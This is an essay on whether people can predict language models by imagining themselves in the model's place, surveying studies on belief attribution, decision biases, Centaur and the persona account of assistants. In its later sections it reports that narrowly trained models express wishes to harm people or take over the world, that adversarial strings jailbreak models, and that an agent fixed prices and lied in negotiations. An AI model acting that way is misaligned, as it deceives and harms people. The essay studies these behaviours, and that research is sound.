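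They found some evidence of this. Of eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when mistakes and correct answers counted equally, and worst when mistakes counted much more heavily, though the scores were then close, at 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model. For this comparison, the researchers estimated people's expectations with a program trained on the survey, rather than asking people directly. All eight models are now far out of date, and newer ones would not make many of the same mistakes, so the study is better evidence about how people generalise than about how often they would be wrong today.

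Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, proposed that people judge AI by what is hard for humans. In their laboratory experiments, people treated failure on a task that is easy for humans as strong evidence that the AI was bad in general, and success on a hard one as strong evidence that it was good. But *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* reports that an AI's mistakes on easy diagrams did not reduce people's use of it significantly more than its mistakes on hard ones. The 577 participants generated diagrams with an AI that made mistakes 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and they used it less when they saw more mistakes.

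It is also unclear whether the people in these experiments were simulating. They may have tried a question themselves, found it easy, and expected it to be easy for the model too, which would be an egocentric error in simulation. Or they may have applied the generalisation that anyone who knows economics can do arithmetic, which is a small theory about people. Either way, the experiments show that expectations drawn from people can mislead us about models.

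### Three different conclusions

It is tempting to infer from all this that language models do not believe anything. But there are three conclusions here, and they need different evidence:

1. People's predictions about language models are unreliable.
2. People's intuitions about whether language models have beliefs are unreliable.
3. Language models have no beliefs.

There is fairly good evidence for the first conclusion when people judge how a model reached an answer, and some evidence when they judge what else it can do. But people can predict some of what models do. Anyone who uses one every day correctly expects it to answer in the right language and roughly on topic.

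The second conclusion does not follow directly from the first. You may be very bad at predicting a strong chess player's moves and still be right that she has beliefs. The better argument for the second conclusion is that a model may seem to have beliefs because you can easily imagine saying what it says for the reasons it gives. If so, it will seem to have them whether or not it works as you do, so the impression is poor evidence about what happens inside it. The model that added 36 and 59, for example, gave the explanation you would have given.

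Simulation theorists should find this argument natural, but it does not apply to everyone. Someone might attribute beliefs to a model because it corrects its mistakes and uses the same fact in many tasks, and the addition study gives her no reason to change her mind.

Even if everyone's intuitions are worthless, the third conclusion does not follow. A broken thermometer that reads 20 degrees gives you no reason to think that it is 20 degrees, but also no reason to think that it isn't. The failure of simulation is not evidence for the conclusion either. Simulation fails because two minds or machines differ, and each differs from the other equally. If a language model tried to predict you by imagining itself in your place, it might also fail, and nobody would conclude that you have no beliefs.

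Likewise, if the programmer gave one of the warehouse vehicles a different controller, the two would no longer predict each other perfectly, but we would learn nothing about whether either of them wants anything.

People can also make the opposite mistake of denying that something has a mind because they can't imagine being it. In 1974 Thomas Nagel argued that we can't know what it is like to be a bat, which finds its way by listening for echoes, but he took it for granted that bats have experiences. Similarly, you may be unable to imagine existing only within separate conversations, with no memory of earlier ones. But some people with severe amnesia forget a conversation within minutes, and they plainly believe things about it while it lasts.

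Gordon's view that we think of anything with a mind as another "I" may make this mistake more tempting. If he is right, people who cannot imagine being a language model cannot think of it as having a mind. That would limit how they can think about the model, but the model might still have beliefs.

### Arguments for and against belief in language models

Philosophers who disagree about whether language models have beliefs mostly do not argue from how easily people can imagine being one. Murray Shanahan, in "Talking about Large Language Models" (2024), warns against taking words like "knows" and "believes" too literally. If you ask a bare language model who first walked on the Moon, he says, you are asking which words are likely to come next, given the text people have written. He thinks that having beliefs about the world requires being able to revise them in light of evidence from it, and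 that a system that only continues text does not do this.

This is a serious objection, and it would hold even if people could predict every word a model produces. It applies less clearly to models that work as agents. A model that runs a program, reads the error message and corrects its code is, in a sense, responding to evidence. Shanahan's argument was mainly about the bare model, and he allowed that such words might fit better if the model were part of a larger system in contact with the world.

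Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite view in "Going Whole Hog" (2025). They start from what models plainly do, such as answering questions and making suggestions. They argue that answering a question normally requires knowledge, and that knowledge requires belief. They reject the reply that a model is "just" predicting words, since a low-level description of how something works does not rule out a description in terms of beliefs. That seems right, because one could also describe a person as just a collection of cells. But a critic can deny that models answer questions in the sense that requires knowledge, and the argument then depends on whether models literally do what we ordinarily say they do.

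In "Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?" (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models have internal states that meet the main philosophical conditions for representing the world. They think beliefs and desires also require dispositions to act that are stable enough, and they call the evidence on whether the models have them inconclusive.

How much the addition study matters depends on what a belief is. Smolin and Wilder quote Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's definition of interpretationism, the view that something has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. On this view, the study matters little, because having beliefs doesn't depend on how the actions are produced. Someone who thinks that beliefs must be discrete inner states, which Ramsey and colleagues take to be the common-sense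 view, will want to look inside the model.

An interpretationist can accept the first conclusion and still attribute beliefs to models, because she does not have to predict a model by imagining being it. Even if people predict it badly that way, someone may still predict it well by another method.

### Whether a theory has to take over

If you can't rely on being like the model, you need information about it. To predict the assistant's plan on Friday, you have to know that it probably has only Friday's message to work from. That is a generalisation about language models, and it could be false of a particular product. But you don't need a theory for the rest of the prediction. Once you ignore what happened on Monday, you can think about how to get from your city to Rome, and you will probably expect the plan to include a flight. A hybrid account therefore suits models as well as people, though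 predicting a model depends more on theory.

Smolin and Wilder tried a method that uses no imagination at all. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player was the werewolf, and how a social science experiment would turn out. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision. They then supposed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the answers to a case, and treated it as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they used this formula:

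> logit Pr(yes) = *α* + *β* · logit(*z*), where *β* > 0

The logit of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which increases as *p* does. The constants *α* and *β* can differ from question to question, so a yes may require a higher degree of belief for some questions than for others. But because *β* is positive, a higher degree of belief makes a yes more likely for every question.

Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Predictions based on the answer to a single question asking for a probability were more than 90% as good as those based on all the other answers. The weakest models were much harder to predict, and their decisions depended more on wording. They often needed more confidence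 to choose an option when the researchers described it as a bet, although the choice was otherwise equivalent.

This is a theory in the ordinary sense, and the data could have refuted it. If no single number had fitted the answers, there would have been little point in speaking of a degree of belief. The results are good evidence that the description is useful for capable models, at least for decisions that depend on one uncertain fact. An interpretationist could go further and say that those models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder do not make that claim, and they grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

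Even if eliminativists can't refute what we say about people's beliefs, they can refute the predictions we make when we attribute beliefs to models. When you predict a model, you rely less on your own reasoning than when you predict a person, and more on information about how models work, some of which will turn out to be wrong.

The difference is smaller for the attributions themselves. If you claim that the assistant believes Helen likes flying and it has no such belief, you are wrong, however you reached the claim. The same is true of the explanation of why Susan left the building.

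Eliminativists may find it easier to make their case about models than about people. Researchers can record everything that happens inside a model, alter any part of it and run it again, which nobody can do with a brain. They might find that nothing in models comes close enough to what we mean by a belief. We could then stop attributing beliefs to models and go on attributing them to people, unless neuroscientists reached the same conclusion about brains.

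## Whether training on human text makes language models simulable

Helen's assistant may add numbers by a method no child learns at school, but it learned to write from people. That gives her a reason to think she can predict it by imagining a person in its place:

1. Engineers train a language model to continue what people have written.
2. A model that does this well writes what a person would have written.
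3. You can often predict what a person would write by putting yourself in that person's place.
4. So you can often predict the model by putting yourself in the place of a person writing the same text.

This argument depends mostly on the second premise, and on how far a model that writes as people do on familiar subjects will also do so on unfamiliar ones. It does not require the model to work like a brain.

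### What the training rewards

In the first stage, pre-training, a network reads part of a document and gives each possible next word a probability. If it gave the actual next word the probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty over an enormous amount of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that good prediction takes more than memory. The network has to be able to multiply to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. If a story is about a man whose ex-colleague wants him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself, the network needs some way of working out what he will do.

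In the second stage, post-training, engineers give the network dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust its weights to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate, whether or not a person would have written them. The first premise therefore describes only part of the training. Anthropic nevertheless reports that AI assistants seem to behave like humans by default, and that it would not know how to train one that did not.

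The penalty in pre-training depends only on the probabilities a network outputs, so two networks that output the same probabilities get the same penalty, however different they are inside. Training therefore favours networks whose outputs match what people write, and it favours human-like processes only if they are an easy way to produce those outputs.

### Agreeing on every training case

Suppose someone trains a small program on Helen's past bookings to predict which of two trains she will take. Helen always takes the cheaper train, but the program has learned to pick the faster one.

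| | Train A | Train B | Helen takes | The program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training case 1 | £40, 3 hours | £60, 5 hours | A | A |
| Training case 2 | £75, 6 hours | £50, 4 hours | B | B |
| Training case 3 | £30, 2 hours | £45, 3 hours | A | A |
| New case | £35, 6 hours | £70, 3 hours | A | B |

In the training cases, the cheaper train is also the faster one, so the program always gives the right answer, and a thousand more such cases would not change the program. If you had predicted its answers by imagining that you wanted to save money, you would have been right in the first three cases and wrong in the fourth.

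Something similar seems to have happened with opinion polls. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) cites a study in which simulated respondents answered much as real ones did when the models could infer the answers from past surveys, but not when asked about a new subject, support for the war in Ukraine.

Language models learn from far more varied material than three train bookings. That material presumably includes many people who took a slow train to save money, and training on those cases would have penalized a model that confused price with speed. This variety makes the argument from training much stronger than the table suggests. But even varied text can't rule out a process that differs from ours and gives the same answers in every case people have written about.

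Whether a language model must work like a human mind to be simulable depends on the account of simulation. Goldman requires a similar process because the similarity explains why a simulation is accurate and why it will still be accurate in a new case. A simulation of a language model could instead be accurate because training has removed most of the cases in which the model's outputs differ from a person's. This explanation covers only cases similar to the training text, and identifying those cases requires information about the model.

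Heal's account, co-cognition, requires less than Goldman's. The model only has to deal with the same subject matter as you do, and move from one thought to another when the first is a reason for the second. People's writing is full of sensible conclusions, so a model that learns to continue it should be good at drawing them. Co-cognition does not cover biases, so they are a useful test of whether models resemble people in the way Goldman's account requires.

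### Do models share human biases?

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 language models choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts presented the purchase as a pleasure, such as a small reward, and others as a practical matter. Like people, all 12 models chose the expensive product more often when the prompt suggested pleasure. On average, the models chose it more than twice as often.

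According to one economic theory, people's choices shift because they pay more attention to quality and less to price when they think of a purchase as a pleasure. Sun and colleagues tested whether ten of the models do the same by making small changes to prices and descriptions. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both changes in attention. Another 62% showed one of them, and 12% showed the opposite of both. So the models' choices shifted as people's do, but apparently for different reasons, if the theory is right about people.

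In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The average prize is infinite, yet people will pay only a little to play. Of the 28 models, 26 named a finite amount, and the median was $10.

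The researchers then capped the prize, which made the game worth exactly $21 on average, and 26 of the models bid that amount. Many models therefore offered more for the game after the cap had made it worse. Someone who imagined being offered both games would have predicted the models' bids fairly well for the first and badly for the second.

Models can also be wrong about people's biases. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict which of two gambles people would choose in nearly 10,000 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble that pays more on average. People's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about monkeys instead, its predictions came closer to what people had done.

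Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn too favorable a view of people because writers and editors remove mistakes from text before readers see it. This is a problem for the argument from training, because even a perfect imitator of human writing would have learned how people write, which doesn't always match how they make choices.

In the same study, when models had to infer someone's preferences from what she had chosen, GPT-4o's inferences closely matched people's, with a correlation of 0.97. People also tend to assume that others are more rational than they really are. So the model resembled people interpreting choices much more than people making them.

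Newer models still tend to choose whichever option is worth more on average. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models chose between a gamble and a certain amount. GPT-5.2 took 99% of the gambles that were worth more on average than the certain amount and 3% of those that were worth less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 84% and 11%. Other differences from people vary by model. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), some models avoided risk more than people did and others sought it more. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one small model's choices fitted neither the standard theory of rational choice nor a leading theory of human choice.

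These results are worse for Goldman's kind of simulation than for Heal's. If you imagine facing GPT-5.2's gambles and notice which option you feel like taking, your own dislike of losing money may mislead you. You will nearly always be right about the model if you instead work out which option is worth more, although that method might fail with another person.

### Centaur

If ordinary text is a poor record of human choices, researchers can train a model on the choices themselves. Binz, Akata and colleagues did this in *Centaur* (2024) and published a later version in *Nature* in 2025. They described 160 psychology experiments in words, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants, and trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to predict each choice.

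They tested the resulting model, Centaur, on participants it had not seen. Its average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Giving every actual choice a probability of 64% would produce a penalty of 0.44, and a probability of 57% would produce 0.56. Centaur also beat a specialised model after researchers changed the story of an experiment from spaceships to magic carpets. In simple economic games, it predicted people's actions correctly 64% of the time, but an artificial agent's actions only 35% of the time. Human participants showed a similar pattern.

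Some of Centaur's success does not seem to come from following the experiments as a person would. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four experiments with an instruction to choose J every time. A person would then have chosen J, but Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the text. Its predictions were even better with the real instructions, though, so they did affect its predictions.

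*Centaur: A model without a theory*, by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, objects that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human thinking. In one of their examples, given in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Centaur can repeat lists of up to 64 items perfectly, whereas most people manage about seven digits. When it fails, it loses the whole list at once, unlike people.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting someone's next choice from producing a whole series of choices. In one game, the first option pays off 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds reverse after 50 turns. A program that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice will be right on most turns, but if it plays the game itself, it may never switch from the first option. Centaur did the same in some runs. The original Llama was worse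 at predicting choices in this game, but it switched more naturally.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself, and reported human-like exploration in one game. Namazova and colleagues later found that it did not behave as people do in that game. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes data from models like Centaur as often hard to tell from human behaviour, so the disagreement continues.

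*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for Centaur. An automated system searched for theories of how people choose between two products, using Centaur in place of human participants. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people. The better of the two final theories had an error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two standard theories. Theories the system found by experimenting on people had an error of 0.018. The researchers think Centaur was good enough because it only had to show which of two theories was better, and because the experiments were similar to ones in its training data. They recommend going back to human participants when either condition fails.

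Other critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this tells us how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, warn against inferring that two systems use the same process because they produce the same output. They gave ordinary language models information about the rewards in one experiment, and the best of them had a penalty of 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51. Their warning does not depend on this comparison, which is loose because they estimated the penalties differently and their models fell almost to chance without the current rewards.

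Centaur should be an especially good case for the argument from training, since its makers trained it directly to match people's choices. You could probably predict its behaviour in an ordinary experiment fairly well by imagining yourself as a participant. This method would fail if Centaur were told to press J every time or given a list of sixty digits to recall.

### Narrow training with broad effects

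Further training can change a model in ways that few people would guess from what it was trained to do. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws. The models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course.

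Researchers now call the effect emergent misalignment and have produced it in other ways. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), narrow training led models to give misaligned answers on other subjects 27% of the time when the training was about medicine or sports, and 35% of the time when it was about finance.

Marks and colleagues propose that training the Assistant to do something makes it more like the sort of character who would do it. Somebody who puts flaws in a customer's code without being asked may well be malicious, while somebody who writes flawed code for a class is being helpful. They compare this to how a child learns to be a bully when praised for bullying, but learns to act when praised for playing a bully in a school play.

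This is a good explanation, but they offered it a year after the result, which they call surprising. It would also have fitted other results, because a person who writes insecure code might be careless, incompetent or joking, and you can't tell from the proposal alone which of these characters the training will favour. The proposal also makes little use of simulation. If you imagine having to write bad code all day, you will probably feel uneasy, but you won't start wanting to rule the world. To expect that, you need a generalisation about the kind of person who usually writes such code.

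Measurements inside the models are better evidence for the proposal than imagination is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes patterns of activity that were present before the extra training. Removing these patterns during training reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the extra training raised it to as much as 45.4%.

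*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activity before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. So researchers may be able to foresee some of the effect by examining the network, rather than by simulating it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) reports that researchers still dispute why such narrow training has such broad effects.

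### Simulating the character instead of the network

Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant as a character and the network as something like its author. Murray Shanahan and two colleagues had made a similar proposal in 2023, in "Role Play with Large Language Models", and illustrated it with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a language model may not have settled on one. If you ask it to reveal the object, then return to the same point in the game and ask again, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. You could predict those earlier answers by imagining a player with an object in mind, but you would be wrong about what produced them.

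In Marks and colleagues' version, the network learns during pre-training to portray many kinds of people and machines, and post-training selects and refines one character. This would explain why assistants sometimes describe themselves as human. When someone asked Claude why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

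*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a more direct test. When researchers told the model Qwen 3 32B to be a nutritionist, it introduced itself as an AI nutritionist. When they shifted its internal activity away from a pattern associated with being an assistant, it often took on a human identity instead. After a larger shift, it began to talk like a mystic.

If you are simulating a character, the network need not be much like you. Readers often guess what someone in a novel will do next without knowing anything about the novelist's brain. They only need the novelist to write characters who think roughly as people do. This fits Gordon's idea of acting a part, and it fits Heal's account because the character's reasons are in the text. Goldman's second condition is harder to apply, because the character has no decision-making of its own. The network's way of working out what such a character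 would do has to match yours.

An author can also make mistakes that a character would not. Language models have sometimes claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, although a competent assistant would know better. Marks and colleagues compare this to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C because the author thinks so. You may therefore mispredict what the Assistant will write even when you are right about what it is trying to do.

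It is also unclear how much of a model's behaviour the character explains. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network has its own goals and merely plays the Assistant. At the other, the network is as neutral as the laws of physics, and any goals belong to the characters.

One of their experiments counts against the simplest form of the second view. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a *user's* message about a coin toss. On heads, the user would ask for a simple probability calculation, and on tails, for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the version without post-training typically gave the two about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences apparently affected what the model wrote for the user.

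Predicting a character correctly does not show that anyone has the character's beliefs. Readers can agree that Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer, although Hamlet does not exist. Helen may likewise be right about what the Assistant believes, in the sense in which characters believe things, and an eliminativist can accept that. But unlike Hamlet, Helen's assistant can book a flight. Something real has to cause the booking, and whether that cause is enough like a belief depends on how the network works.

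### When the character is a poor guide

Character-based prediction should work best in conversations like those people often write, when the reasons in the text determine what a helpful person would say. If Helen mentions while planning her trip that her father has died, she can expect the model to offer sympathy before it gives her more train times.

Predicting a model's response by imagining a helpful assistant should fail for inputs that have no natural place in a conversation with one. When Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 nothing but the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it replied with computer code, as if it were continuing a program. Other researchers have found that a model asked to repeat one word many times may eventually drift into text resembling its training data. They have also used automated searches to find strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful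 requests.

Further training may cause failures that are harder to notice. Marks and colleagues imagine engineers who train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to portray a liar, or it might switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. Most people would imagine the liar and might try to catch her out with a clever question, but the second character has nothing to hide. Likewise, a model rewarded for keeping users talking might learn to switch to whichever character holds their attention, even if none of the characters has the goal of keeping them talking.

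Marks and colleagues expect that much longer post-training would leave more room for such mechanisms. They had not noticed the character becoming a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they think it could happen.

An agent's behavior on long autonomous tasks is hard to predict partly because small errors add up. If you can predict each step with 99% accuracy, and your errors are independent, your chance of predicting a hundred steps in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. You can do better by watching the agent and correcting your predictions as it goes, but then you are predicting only its next step, which was also the easier task with Centaur. People also rarely write down every step of a week's work, so the model has less to imitate. Engineers often train agents for such work by rewarding success.

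Even so, an agent may behave in recognisably human ways on a long task. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximise a business's profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. You might have predicted this by imagining a ruthless manager, but probably not by imagining the polite assistant that Helen talks to about trains.
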